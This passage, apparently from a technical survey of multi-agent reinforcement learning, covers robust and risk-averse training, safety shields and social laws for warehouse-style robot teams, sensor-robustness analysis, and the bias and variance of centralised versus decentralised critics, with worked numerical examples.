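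Li and colleagues prove that, as time goes to infinity, the belief-based policy does at least as well as the one that uses fixed probabilities, because the beliefs converge to the true types. This result doesn't cover the first few encounters, when a hostile robot may do most of its damage. An adversary could also behave exactly like a healthy robot until it attacks, and until then Bayes' rule would have no evidence to distinguish the two. The model assumes a single attacker and a type that stays the same throughout the episode, so it doesn't cover a robot that breaks down halfway through a shift. The proof does allow for agents that see only part of the state. In experiments on a matrix game, a foraging game and StarCraft II, the method withstood several kinds of attack better than earlier defences.

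Agents in an ordinary Dec-POMDP never need to randomise, but Li and colleagues point out that if a teammate may be hostile, an equilibrium in deterministic policies may not exist. Randomising can then protect the team's reward but make the agents harder to predict.

### Risk aversion and how far behaviour can move

The worst-case objective gives an unlikely partner the same weight as a likely one. Risk-averse training is a compromise between the worst case and the average. It imagines an adversary that can change the partner's behaviour but pays a penalty that grows with the size of the change. With one standard penalty, the agent's objective becomes

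−(1/τ) log E[ exp(−τu) ]

where u is its reward and the average E is over the partner's actual behaviour. When τ is close to 0, this is the average reward, and as τ grows it approaches the worst case. Gonzales and colleagues combine risk aversion with a bonus for random choices, similar to the one in high-entropy training. A joint policy is a risk-averse equilibrium if no agent can improve this combined objective by changing its own policy alone.

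Their main result for predictability is that small errors in value estimates can change which actions agents choose. Suppose two agents earn 1 if both choose A, α if both choose B, and 0 otherwise. Both matches are Nash equilibria, and standard rules for choosing between them select A if α is 0.99 and B if α is 1.01. An error of 0.02 in one estimate can therefore change what both agents do.

For risk-averse equilibria, Gonzales and colleagues prove a bound on this change. If Q and Q′ are two sets of value estimates, then

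‖π(Q) − π(Q′)‖₁ ≤ (c/μ) · max |Q − Q′|

The left side adds up the changes in all the action probabilities. On the right, c is a constant, and μ is larger when the agents are more risk-averse or receive a larger bonus for randomness. Halving the largest error in the estimates halves the limit on how much behaviour can change. Most guarantees from worst-case training concern reward, but this one limits changes in the agents' behaviour, so two developers whose estimates differ slightly would end up with similar policies.

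The bound applies only when there is a single equilibrium, and a small bonus for randomness does not guarantee one. With the entropy coefficient of 0.1 from the earlier corridor example, robots that learn from average reward can still settle on either left or right. Gonzales and colleagues also assume that every agent sees the full state.

Even where the bound holds, it only limits how much probabilities change, so individual actions can still be hard to forecast. If two robots each go left half the time in every training run, their policies are stable, but a newcomer still faces 1 bit of uncertainty about which way a robot will go at each meeting.

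### How much data robust training needs

The more agents there are, the more joint actions a robust method may have to try in the simulator. Wang (2026), in *Breaking the Joint Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, shows that the number of samples doesn't have to grow with the number of joint actions. The result covers games in which each player may have its own reward. Let S be the number of states, H the number of steps, Aᵢ the number of actions of player i, A* the largest of these numbers, and ε the permitted error. D is the smaller of H and 1/ρ, for the smallest ρ that any player uses. Leaving out constants and logarithms, an earlier bound for the same problem and Wang's new one are:

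- earlier: S · H³ · D · (A₁ × A₂ × … × Aₙ) / ε²
- new: S · H⁵ · D⁴ · A* / ε⁴

For ten robots with five actions each, the product in the earlier bound is 9,765,625, while A* is 5. The new bound depends directly on the number of players only through a logarithm, but it grows faster as the permitted error shrinks. Halving ε multiplies the new bound by 16 and the earlier one by 4. With ten robots, ten steps and ρ = 0.5, the new bound is lower at ε = 0.1, but the earlier one is lower at ε = 0.01. By defining the uncertainty set differently, two other results get bounds that depend on the sum of the action-set sizes, which is 50 here.

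Wang assumes that every player sees the full state, that the rewards are known and only the transitions are uncertain, and that the algorithm can query the simulator for the next state after any joint action in any state. Both bounds also grow in proportion to S. The theorem removes one source of exponential growth, but in a warehouse S itself still grows exponentially with the number of robots. Ten robots that can each stand in any of 110 cells and face four ways have about 10²⁶ possible arrangements, even before counting the shelves.

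Its solution also needs coordination at deployment. Wang's algorithm finds a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which a random device recommends an action to each player and no player gains by deciding in advance to ignore the recommendation. Robots could do this without a central controller if they shared a source of random numbers, but they would still need to see the whole state.

### What caution costs when the partner is willing

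In the Stag Hunt, two players each hunt a stag or a hare. In the version that Gonzales and colleagues use, each player earns 4 if both hunt the stag. A player who hunts the hare earns 2 whatever the other does, and one who hunts the stag alone earns nothing. The worst-case strategy is always to hunt the hare, since it guarantees 2, but two players who follow it each earn half of what they would if both hunted the stag.

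Risk aversion has a milder form of the same effect. If the partner hunts the stag with probability q, joining in earns 4q on average, which is better than 2 when q is above 0.5. Under the risk-averse objective, leaving aside the bonus for randomness, q must exceed

1 / (1 + exp(−2τ))

This is 0.73 for τ = 0.5 and 0.88 for τ = 1. Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues (2026) reach the same qualitative conclusion in *The Price of Paranoia*, using a different measure of risk. They add that partners who are still learning sometimes abandon the stag just to explore, and a cautious agent may respond by giving up on cooperation. They propose leaving the reward objective unchanged and having the agent learn less from its stag hunts while its partner is unpredictable.

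Gonzales and colleagues trained agents on a version of the Stag Hunt played on a nine-by-nine grid. The most risk-averse teams settled on hunting hares and scored about 20, while less cautious teams hunted stags and scored about 60. When the experimenters made one partner sometimes repeat a fixed action, the cautious agents kept a larger share of their original score. But an agent that kept all of its 20 points would still score less than one that kept 40 per cent of 60, which is 24.

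Risk aversion had a better trade-off in Overcooked, where it barely changed the scores of agents that played with their own partners. When the partner took a fixed action 30 per cent of the time, moderately risk-averse agents kept 60 to 80 per cent of their score, while less risk-averse agents and those trained towards Nash equilibria kept less than 40 per cent.

In some tasks, moderate caution even raises the reward. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies games in which the players share a reward but each has a penalty for its own effort deducted. In one example, two robots push an object towards a target that requires a total force of 3. The shared reward is −½(a₁ + a₂ − 3)², and each robot also loses ½aᵢ². Without risk aversion, each pushes with an average force of 1 and relies on the other to do more. Ignoring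 random variation in the forces, each then has a payoff of −1. A risk-averse robot pushes harder because it prepares for a partner that does less than expected. If each pushes with a force of 1.2, the payoff rises to −0.9, the highest possible with equal efforts. If each pushes with a force close to 1.5, the object almost reaches the target, but the effort penalty lowers the payoff to about −1.125.

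They also prove that enough risk aversion limits free-riding in symmetric two-player games of this kind. If τ exceeds C/δ², where C depends on the game and the amount of randomness, the players' effort costs differ by at most δ in any equilibrium. This is because a player who leaves the work to its partner loses most if the partner stops. The Overcooked agents that left the onions to their partners had a similar weakness. The theorem doesn't apply directly to a Dec-POMDP, whose agents have no private costs. The same paper also reports that risk aversion lowered performance in some other games.

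### Who chooses the uncertainty set

The theorems take the set of possible changes as given, so the developer has to decide what it includes. In theory, ρ should reflect an estimate of how far deployment may differ from the simulator. For the building-control tests, the researchers trained agents in one environment and chose the ρ that worked well in two others. An operator can copy this procedure only if they already have some examples of changed conditions.

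Training for the worst case can fail if the set of possible partners is too wide. In a kitchen where neither cook can finish a dish alone, a partner who does nothing reduces every policy's deliveries to zero. If the set includes that partner, all policies have the same worst-case score, so training does not favour the good ones. Including every convention can also lower the average score. In the Cat and Dog game, an Alice trained for the worst case always removes the wall and earns 5. If 99 per cent of the Bobs she meets share her convention, using the light would earn an average of 9.8 per game, which is 4.8 more.

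A narrow set avoids these problems but leaves more environments outside the guarantee. In the two-environment example, the team that plays (1, 1) is guaranteed 0.7 only in the environments the developer listed. If a third environment pays 0.1 for (1, 1) and 0.9 for (2, 1), the cautious choice is worse there, and the theorem doesn't rule this out. Testing can show that a particular simulated change lies within the set, but not that the warehouse will never change in some other way.

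## The view that guarantees must be enforced outside the learned policy

Worst-case training protects a team's average return over a stated set of changes, but a team with a good average can still have a rare collision. Researchers in formal methods, the field that proves properties of programs and machines, conclude that a safety rule should not depend on what a neural network has learned. They let the network pursue the reward and surround it with a simpler component whose effect they can prove.

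Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2024), in *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments*, explain why driverless cars need more than a penalty for collisions during training. No time saved can justify a collision, so the penalty ought to be infinite, but extreme penalties cause problems for learning. The agent also has to experience the penalty before it can learn from it. Yang and Yoshida (2026), in *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, trained pairs of agents to reach targets on a three-by-three grid. A collision penalty made collisions fall faster during training, but some remained. Agents with a shield had no collisions at any stage.

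### How a shield works

Building and using a shield takes four steps:

1. The designer writes a finite model of whatever matters for safety. For each state and action, the model lists every state that could come next, without probabilities.
2. The designer marks the states that break the safety rule, such as those in which two robots share a cell.
3. An algorithm finds the states from which the robots can still keep the rule. It removes the bad states, then removes any state in which every action might lead to a removed one, and repeats this until nothing more drops out. What remains is the safe set.
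4. While the robots run, the shield permits only actions whose possible results all lie in the safe set.

Suppose a robot drives towards a shelf at up to 3 cells per step. At each step it can raise its speed by 1, keep it or lower it by 1, and it then moves as many cells as its new speed. At speed 2 with no free cell ahead, it is bound to crash, because even braking leaves it at speed 1. The same is true at speed 3 with one free cell or none. The algorithm removes these three states in its first round. In the second round it removes speed 3 with two free cells, since braking there leads to speed 2 with none. The third round removes nothing. So at speed 2 with three free cells ahead, the shield blocks acceleration, because the robot would reach the last free cell at speed 3 and crash at the next step whatever it did.

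*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer et al., 2024) distinguishes two ways to apply the filter. Pre-shielding removes unsafe actions before the agent chooses, while post-shielding replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one. Either way, a robot that starts in the safe set never leaves it, whatever its network outputs, during both training and deployment. With post-shielding, however, an observer needs a copy of the shield as well as the network to predict the robot's next action.

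The proof holds only if the model includes everything that could happen. Melcer, Amato and Tripakis point out in *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that the model can otherwise be crude. Theirs tracks only the agents' relative positions and ignores walls and rewards. A model that leaves out skidding gives no guarantee on a wet floor. But a model can also include too much. If braking might fail at any step, the model has to allow for it failing at every step, because it contains no probabilities. No moving robot would then be safe, so the shield would never let one start.

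In *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, the same three researchers train a shield for tasks where every agent sees the full state. This removes the need for a model and a written safety rule, but safety again depends on learning.

### Two robots and one corridor

Two robots wait at opposite ends of a corridor too narrow for them to pass each other. Each can enter or wait, and the only unsafe combination is both entering. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Ehlers and colleagues, 2021) presents a central shield that monitors joint actions. A shield like this would step in only when both robots try to enter. It would have to receive both robots' choices before either moves, which requires instant communication.

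If each robot has its own shield, every combination of permitted actions has to be safe. The simplest way to ensure this is to permit an action only if it is safe whatever the other robot does. Entering a space that the other robot might also enter never passes that test, so both robots wait for ever. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) gives a two-agent example with the same structure, in which the team gets the highest reward when one particular agent goes ahead. A central shield allows that agent to go ahead, but separate shields that apply this test do not.

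*Shield Decentralization* describes a less restrictive method. It starts from one safe joint action and tries to add individual actions one at a time, keeping each only if every new combination it creates is safe. In the corridor, it could start with both robots waiting. Letting the west robot enter adds only the combination where west enters and east waits, which is safe. Letting the east robot enter as well would allow both to enter and collide, so the algorithm rejects that action, which gives the west robot right of way.

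Melcer and colleagues prove that shields split in this way enforce the original safety rule. The robots don't have to communicate, but each must see the same safety-relevant information and be able to work out the shield's next state without knowing what the others did. A poster by Melcer (2024) reports no collisions in grid tasks during training or evaluation, compared with thousands during training without a shield.

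Which robot has right of way depends on the starting action and the order in which the algorithm tries the other actions, so it is a convention like those that joint training produces. If one manufacturer's shields give priority to the west robot and another's to the east robot, both shields could permit entry and the robots would collide. The proof doesn't rule this out, because it covers only robots whose shields came from the same split.

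Adalat and colleagues make such arrangements explicit as contracts, in which each agent promises to obey a rule that the others may rely on. If the east robot promises always to wait, the west robot's shield can let it enter. An earlier method, in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024), puts the agents in order and lets each rely only on promises from those before it. Adalat and colleagues check all the promises together, so two agents can rely on each other. During training, an algorithm tries several proven contracts and favours the one with the highest team reward. Adalat and colleagues prove that the best safe policy remains available if one of the contracts can express it. Their agents choose actions based on the full state.

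### When the robots see different things

A warehouse robot sees only the cells next to it. Suppose two robots face each other in a corridor with one empty cell between them. If both move forward, they collide, but each sees an empty cell ahead, just as it would if the other robot were far away. A shield that uses only the current observation can't distinguish these situations, so to prevent collisions it has to stop one of the robots from entering any empty corridor cell. If eastbound robots have right of way, westbound robots can never drive through a corridor, even when no other robot is in it.

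*Shield Decomposition* extends shields to agents that see different things. Its method first builds a central shield, then chooses a set of permitted actions for each agent in each state. When several states look the same to an agent, it may take only actions permitted in all of them, so the sets must be compatible across agents and states. Suppose two agents must take the same action in one state and opposite actions in another, and only agent 1 can tell the states apart. If the designer fixes agent 1's action, agent 2 needs a different action in each state but can't tell which state it is in. If the designer fixes agent 2's action, agent 1 can adapt and both states are safe.

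The number of combinations to check grows exponentially with the number of states. With 30 states and two options in each, there are about a billion. Melcer and colleagues therefore translate the problem into a logical formula and give it to a SAT solver, a program that searches efficiently for values that make the formula true. The general problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve every case. Their method always finishes, but it sometimes fails to find a shield that exists.

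Memory can make up for some of what an agent can't see. Yang and Yoshida show this with two agents that see nothing and must reach their targets without colliding. Their observations never change, so no shield based on the current observation can help. Yang and Yoshida's shields follow a fixed sequence of safe positions and permit only the actions that lead to the next one. By counting steps, each agent knows where the other should be. The sequence ends with both at their targets, and the calculated probability of a collision is 0. This works only if both agents start where the designer expected and stay in step.

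In general, each of their shields keeps a list of the situations consistent with what its agent has seen, and permits only actions that are safe in all of them. They tested two versions on small grids with agents that chose at random among the permitted actions. These are the results for a four-by-four grid with nine obstacles, which leaves only seven free cells:

| Agents | View radius | Shield | Runs with a collision | Runs with a shield failure | Runs in which all reached their targets |
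|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | – | None | 72.7% | – | 27.3% |
| 2 | 2 | Permissive | 0% | 0% | 92.9% |
| 2 | 1 | Permissive | 0% | 0% | 90.6% |
| 2 | 0 | Permissive | 0% | 32.5% | 29.5% |
| 3 | – | None | 96.9% | – | 3.1% |
| 3 | 2 | Permissive | 0% | 2.2% | 53.3% |
| 3 | 1 | Permissive | 0% | 41.4% | 25.6% |

A shield fails when it has no set of actions it can guarantee to be safe, and from that point safety is no longer guaranteed. With three agents and a view radius of 1, this happened in two runs out of five. A stricter version never failed, but it often stopped the agents from moving. Even with two agents and a view radius of 2, both reached their targets in only 5.1 per cent of runs.

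Tracking the possible situations takes a lot of computation, because k states have 2ᵏ possible subsets. Latha, Reji and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Robust POMDPs with ω-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, show that hidden information makes it much harder to decide whether even a single agent can stay safe when the transition probabilities are known only to lie within certain limits. If the agent sees the full state, an algorithm can decide in linear time whether some strategy is certain to avoid the bad states. If part of the state is hidden, the problem is EXPTIME-complete, so every algorithm for it takes exponential time in the worst case. It is then undecidable whether some strategy can avoid the bad states with at least a given probability, such as 99.9 per cent.

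Researchers have tried to handle larger problems by dividing them up. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning* reports that this kept a single agent with a partial view safe in environments a hundred times larger than other model-based methods could handle. For teams, *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) combines a learned model with shields that adjust to the agents around them, but it guarantees safety only with high probability.

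### Social laws

A warehouse could also solve the corridor problem by making each corridor one-way. Such a rule is a social law, which restricts every agent so that each can reach its goal no matter which permitted policies the others follow. Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the idea in 1992 for deterministic environments, and Tennenholtz and Yoram Moses applied it to traffic rules for mobile robots that year.

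A one-way rule is also a convention, but the operator can publish it, and robots from any manufacturer can follow it. An outsider who knows the rule can also predict that there will be no oncoming traffic, without knowing how the robots learned.

*Social Laws for Multi-agent Coordination in Stochastic Environments* (Fernandez, Probine and colleagues, 2026) extends social laws to environments with random outcomes, where each agent has its own reward. In one example, two agents start in opposite corners of a two-by-two grid, and each wants to reach the other's corner. Without a law, neither can guarantee itself any reward, because the other might always cause a collision. If a law allows both to move only clockwise, they take different routes and both arrive.

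To measure how well a law works, they compare what an agent expects when it plans alone with what it could end up with. The calculation has three steps:

1. For each agent i, find the highest expected return Eᵢ that it could earn if the others followed a simple default, such as standing still. Record every action that is part of an optimal plan, since there may be several equally good plans.
2. Let all the agents act at once, restricted to their recorded actions, and find the combination that is worst for agent i. Call the resulting return Fᵢ.
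3. Divide Fᵢ by Eᵢ. The law's robustness α is the lowest of these ratios over all the agents.

With positive rewards, every agent that plans as if it were alone then earns at least αEᵢ on average. A stricter law can raise α but lower the guaranteed return. If a speed limit gives α = 1 and Eᵢ = 40, it guarantees 40, while a looser law with α = 0.8 and Eᵢ = 60 guarantees 48.

Fernandez and colleagues tested this on grids two cells wide. When every move succeeded, agents that travelled along separate lanes had a robustness of 1 without any law. Agents that swapped corners had a low robustness, because each had many equally good routes and some combinations collided. A clockwise rule, which also fixed where agents could change lanes, raised their robustness to 1. When moves sometimes went wrong, no law achieved perfect robustness.

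In another test, agents could move fast and risk slipping, or move slowly at twice the cost per step. When fast moves slipped, a law requiring slow movement improved the guaranteed return for agents travelling in opposite directions in separate lanes. When agents had to swap corners, combining this law with the clockwise rule helped on short grids but added more cost than it saved on long ones, and the law only added cost without the clockwise rule.

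All of this assumes that the designer knows the environment and that every agent obeys the law and follows its own optimal plan. A learned policy may be only nearly optimal and take an action that the calculation did not include. Fernandez and colleagues suggest covering such policies by including nearly optimal actions, though this could lower the guarantee. They also mention earlier research on systems of rules that still work when a limited number of agents disobey. The guarantee concerns average return, so a law with a robustness below 1 may still permit collisions.

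### How much sensor error a finished policy tolerates

An operator may prefer to leave a trained policy as it is and find out how far conditions can change before it stops being good enough. Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*, answer this for one agent whose sensors get worse. Let Z₀ be the expected probabilities of each sensor reading, V(Z₀) the policy's expected return with them, and Δ the largest loss the operator will accept. The aim is to find the largest δ for which

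V(Z₀) − V(Z) ≤ Δ

for every Z whose probabilities all lie within δ of those in Z₀.

Suppose a sensor tells a robot whether a corridor is clear, and the corridor is clear half the time. The robot enters if the reading is "clear" and otherwise takes a detour. It earns 10 for a clear corridor, 0 for a blocked one and 6 for the detour. If the sensor is right with probability p, the average return is

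½[10p + 6(1 − p)] + ½[6p + 0(1 − p)] = 3 + 5p

With p = 0.95, the robot earns 7.75. If the operator will accept a loss of 0.5, p can fall to 0.85, so δ is 0.1.

Real policies use memory, so Kraske and colleagues represent the policy as a controller with a finite number of memory states. The environment and the controller together form a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on the current one. An algorithm can then calculate the worst return for any δ. The worst return never improves as δ grows, so a search can find the answer by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. After 24 halvings, the interval is narrower than one ten-millionth.

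The answer depends on whether the error rates can change with what the policy remembers. In one example, a rover checks the texture and grain size of sand before crossing it. Angular sand is passable only if it is small, and smooth sand only if it is large. A rover that mistakes large angular sand for large smooth sand drives in and gets stuck. If it also mistakes large for small, the errors cancel out and it correctly takes the detour. Some errors cancel this way when the error rates are fixed. If the rates can depend on the rover's memory, the worst case is a texture error that occurs only after a correct size reading. Allowing this dependence gives a lower, more cautious δ, but an algorithm can calculate it in polynomial time, while calculating δ for fixed rates may take exponential time.

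Kraske and colleagues' programs can handle tens of thousands of states. The analysis doesn't reduce performance because it leaves the policy unchanged. However, it requires a correct model of everything except the sensor, and it assumes that the sensor never produces a reading that the original model ruled out. It also bounds only the loss of average return, unless the designer defines the reward so that the return measures the probability of staying safe.

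### Verifying several learned policies

The same approach could in principle work for a team, because fixed policies also turn a multi-agent environment into a Markov chain. Each state of the chain would have to include the state of the environment and every agent's memory. In the smallest warehouse, with ten memory states per controller and without counting any shelves, the chain would have about 19 million states for two robots and about 10³⁶ for ten.

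Neural networks make this harder. A recurrent network, the usual kind with memory, stores its memory as a list of real numbers, so a verifier would first have to replace the network with a finite controller and prove that the two behave alike. As with tests of a frozen fleet, the operator would also have to start again after retraining any robot.

Yang and Yoshida avoid this problem by leaving the policies out of the calculation. They use PRISM, a program that checks probabilistic models, to find the lowest and highest probabilities of a collision across all behaviour the shields permit. An operator could retrain the networks without repeating the proof, as long as every robot kept its shield and the model remained accurate.

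## Does information available only in training help agents that act without it?

Shields and social laws limit what agents may do, but the agents still have to learn to work together within those limits. Supporters of CTDE expect a centralised critic to help because it evaluates the agents' actions jointly. The designers of MADDPG, an early algorithm with such a critic, argued that the extra information makes coordinated behaviour easier to learn. Later papers suggested that a centralised critic also stabilises training and reduces its variance. *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) points out that these papers did not compare their methods with versions that gave each agent its own critic.

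### Both critics give the same average update

After an agent acts, the algorithm takes the direction in which the actor's parameters would make that action more likely, and multiplies it by the critic's estimate of the return. The average of these products is the policy gradient:

gᵢ = E[ Q · ∇ log πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ) ]

A decentralised critic estimates Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ), the team's return given one agent's own history and action. A centralised critic estimates Q(h, a), the return given everyone's histories and actions. Lyu and colleagues prove that, once both critics have learned their values exactly,

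Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) = E[ Q(h, a) | hᵢ, aᵢ ]

The decentralised critic's value is the average of the centralised critic's values over everything the teammates might have seen and done. The rest of the gradient depends only on the agent's own history and action, so both critics give the same gradient on average, whether the averaging happens inside the critic or during the actor's updates.

The Climb Game shows what follows for coordination. These are its payoffs:

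| Agent 1 \ Agent 2 | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| B | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 6 | 5 |

If both agents start by choosing at random, agent 1 earns an average of −6.3 for A, −7.7 for B and 3.7 for C. A decentralised critic learns these averages. A centralised critic learns that (A, A) earns 11, but agent 1's updates for A use the values 11, −30 and 0 equally often, and these also average −6.3. Either way, both agents shift towards C.

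In *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Lyu, Baisero and colleagues trained 50 teams with each type of critic, and both types led to (C, C), which earns 5. A single controller for both agents always found (A, A), which earns 11, because it can make that pair more likely without also making (A, B) more likely. Bhustali and colleagues tested the same game and found that agents with a centralised critic often settled on (B, B), which earns 7, and reached (A, A) only in a few unusual runs.

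The theorem implies that a centralised critic does not push the agents towards a joint policy that only a central controller could carry out. But because the average update stays the same, replacing a decentralised critic with a centralised one gives no added reason to expect separate training runs to reach the same convention. The theorem leaves open whether other uses of central training can improve coordination. ACPO, for example, changes what each agent conditions its choice on, as well as what the critic receives.

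### More information can make updates noisier

Suppose agent 1 chooses a food for breakfast and agent 2 chooses a drink. Cereal with milk earns 3, pickles with vodka earns 1, and the other two combinations earn nothing. If agent 2 picks milk or vodka with equal probability, a decentralised critic always gives agent 1's choice of cereal a value of 1.5. A centralised critic gives it 3 when agent 2 picks milk and 0 when agent 2 picks vodka. The average is the same, but the centralised values have a variance of 2.25 and the decentralised ones have none.

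Lyu and colleagues prove that this holds generally. With exact critics, the variance of the gradient is never lower with a centralised critic than with a decentralised one. The additional variance comes from

Var[ Q(h, a) | hᵢ, aᵢ ]

which measures how much the centralised value changes with things the agent can't see. These include the teammates' observations as well as their actions. In another of their examples, each of two agents sees a random bit and has to guess the other's. The team earns 10 if both are right, loses 10 if both are wrong, and otherwise earns 0. A decentralised critic always gives a value of 0, which is all that either agent can expect. The centralised values are 10, −10 or 0, with a variance of 50, and none of that variation helps an agent guess better.

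### When the critic already has the answer

Many CTDE algorithms give the critic the true state instead of the joint history, which can teach agents not to gather information. Suppose a requested shelf is equally likely to be to the left or the right of a junction. A robot at the junction earns 10 points for turning the correct way and loses 10 for turning the wrong way. It can also scan, which loses 1 point but reveals the correct side. The best strategy is to scan and then turn towards the shelf. But the state is the same before and after the scan, because scanning changes what the robot knows without moving anything.

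If the robot always turns correctly after a scan, scanning is worth −1 + 10 = 9 points, while guessing is worth 0 on average. Suppose that the robot scans with probability c when it arrives and otherwise guesses at random. A critic that receives only the state learns a single value V for the junction, averaged over all the decisions that the robot makes there. Each delivery involves one decision before any scan and, with probability c, another one after it. Leaving out discounting, this gives

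V = [ c(−1 + V) + (1 − c) × 0 + c × 10 ] / (1 + c)

and so V = 9c. A common way to estimate an action's value is to add its immediate reward to the critic's value for the next state. For a scan, the result is 9c − 1.

If the robot starts out equally likely to scan, turn left or turn right, c is one third and the estimate is 2 instead of 9. If c is below one ninth, the estimate is negative, and training makes scans rarer until the robot only guesses. With R points at stake instead of 10, the estimate is too low by R(1 − c) + c, which grows without limit as R does. Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2022) also describe the bias as potentially unbounded in *A Deeper Understanding of State-Based Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, but they prove only that a bias can occur.

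The general proof relies on the same mismatch. Two joint histories can imply the same probabilities over states but lead the agents to act differently, so the histories have different values. The average of the state values, weighted by those probabilities, is the same for both histories, so it can't equal both of their values.

The bias also appears in Dec-Tiger, a standard test problem in which a tiger is behind one of two doors. The team loses 2 points each time the agents listen, and each agent then hears the correct side with probability 0.85. The team earns 20 if both agents open the safe door, loses 50 if both open the tiger's door and loses 100 if they open different doors. Lyu and colleagues consider agents that listen twice and then each open the door that seems safer, with an agent choosing at random if its own two observations conflict. This policy has a true value of −16.175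 at the start, made up of −4 for listening and −12.175 for opening the doors.

A critic that receives only the state gives listening a value of −18.175. In any given state, these agents listen in two decisions out of three, and the critic has no record of how often they have already listened. It therefore values the policy as if they would listen three times on average. The value is still −18.175 when both agents have twice heard the tiger on the left and are almost certain to open the right-hand door together. Listening once more would then be worth about 17.9. (The paper gives 19.93, which leaves out the cost of that last round of listening.)

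A critic that receives both the joint history and the state avoids this bias. At the junction, it gives different values to a robot that has scanned and one that hasn't, so it correctly values a scan at 9. With exact values, the critics compare as follows:

| What the critic receives | Average gradient | Variance of the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| One agent's history | Correct | Lowest of the three unbiased critics |
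| Joint history | Correct | At least as high as with one agent's history |
| Joint history and state | Correct | At least as high as with the joint history |
| State only | Can be biased | If unbiased, at least as high as with the joint history |

A correct gradient leads to a local optimum at best, as in the Climb Game. Agents that follow a biased gradient may not reach even that. The bias enters when the critic's estimate replaces part of the actual return. Lyu and colleagues note that the gradient stays unbiased if an algorithm uses full returns from simulated play and uses the state's value only as a baseline to subtract from them.

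### Experiments on common benchmarks

On most benchmarks, Lyu and colleagues found that decentralised critics and centralised critics based on histories performed about equally well. The tasks included catching prey, pushing boxes and StarCraft combat. They ran each method 20 times.

Where the results differed, the centralised critic was usually less stable. In a maze with two paths, agents earn points for every new cell they reach, so the best plan is to split up. Agents trained with the centralised critic both took the longer path instead. In Dec-Tiger, agents trained with the centralised critic stopped listening and opened an agreed door at once, for an average return of −15, while those with decentralised critics did better. The centralised critic also fell behind in a pursuit task when the grid grew from 6 × 6 to 12 × 12.

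Critics that received only the state did best in most StarCraft scenarios, despite their possible bias. Lyu and colleagues attribute this to the benchmarks, where a unit sees everything within a certain distance and units farther away rarely affect what it should do. An agent can therefore play well using little more than its latest observation, so different histories that lead to the same state have similar values. A critic that receives only the state does little harm by averaging over these histories, and the state is a shorter and cleaner input than a long history.

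The results were closer to the theory when agents had to gather information. In the 2022 experiments by Lyu and colleagues, critics based on joint histories clearly outperformed state-only critics in Dec-Tiger, and critics that received both the joint history and the state did best.

Bias can occasionally help. In one task, two agents can push a box to a nearby target for 10 points or a distant one for 100. Both types of history-based critic led the agents to the nearby target, while the state-only critic led them to the distant one. Lyu and colleagues suggest that bias can sometimes move a team out of a poor local optimum, but the theory doesn't guarantee that the team will move towards a better one.

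### Values that are easier to learn

Defenders of centralised critics can reply that real critics are never exact. In the breakfast example, a centralised critic can learn each combination's payoff from only a few samples. A decentralised critic has to learn an average over agent 2's choices from returns that vary between 0 and 3. When agent 2's policy changes, that average changes and the decentralised critic's estimate becomes outdated, while the centralised critic's values for the four combinations stay the same.

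The best results in Dec-Tiger support this reply. A critic that receives both history and state has the highest variance in theory, yet it outperformed less noisy critics in several tasks. Lyu and colleagues accept that easier learning can outweigh the added noise, and they recommend this critic as the first choice for an unfamiliar task. They prefer decentralised critics when central training is difficult or impossible. As a team grows, a centralised critic needs a larger input, and its values depend on more things that each agent can't see.

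Extra information in training can therefore help an algorithm find a good policy by improving the estimates the agents learn from. How much it helps depends on the task.

### Limits on what privileged information can achieve

Privileged information is information that the learning algorithm has but the deployed agent lacks. Lyu and colleagues showed that an algorithm can use it without biasing the gradient when the critic receives both history and state, an idea that comes from an earlier method for single agents. The guarantee covers only the direction of learning. Finding the best decentralised policy remains hard in the worst case, however much information is available in training, because Bernstein and colleagues proved the problem hard even for a planner with a complete model of the task.

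Copying a better-informed policy can also lead to the wrong behaviour. At the junction, a teacher that knows where the shelf is always turns the correct way and earns 10. It never scans, because it already knows the position, so a robot can't learn to scan by imitating it. A robot that doesn't know the shelf's position sees the teacher turn left half the time and right half the time. If the robot copies those probabilities, it earns 0 on average, although it could earn 9 by scanning first.

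If the agents exchange all their observations at every step during deployment, they can keep one joint belief about the state. For a team of fixed size and a finite horizon, planning is then only as hard as for a single decision-maker facing a hidden state.

### The price of decentralisation

The maintenance study by Bhustali and colleagues also shows how the cost of separate control varies with the training method. Each of the four components can be undamaged, seriously damaged or failed. At every step, an agent can inspect its component, repair it or do nothing. Repairs cost between 30 and 90 and inspections between 3 and 8, while failure of the whole system carries a penalty of 750. Inspections sometimes give wrong results. The price of decentralisation is the extra cost of the learned policy relative to the near-optimal central one:

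(C_dec − C*) / C* × 100%

The number of components the system needs determines how much redundancy it has. The table gives the price for the best of ten training runs with each method, calculated from the study's costs. IACC and IAC are basic methods that differ mainly in that IACC has a centralised critic and IAC has decentralised ones. MAPPO and IPPO differ in the same way.

| Method | Information at deployment | Critic in training | One component needed | Two needed | Three needed | All four needed |
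|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JAC, a single controller | Shared | Centralised | 1.0% | 3.7% | 2.6% | 0.3% |
| DCMAC, separate choices | Shared | Centralised | 6.8% | 4.2% | 2.4% | 0.3% |
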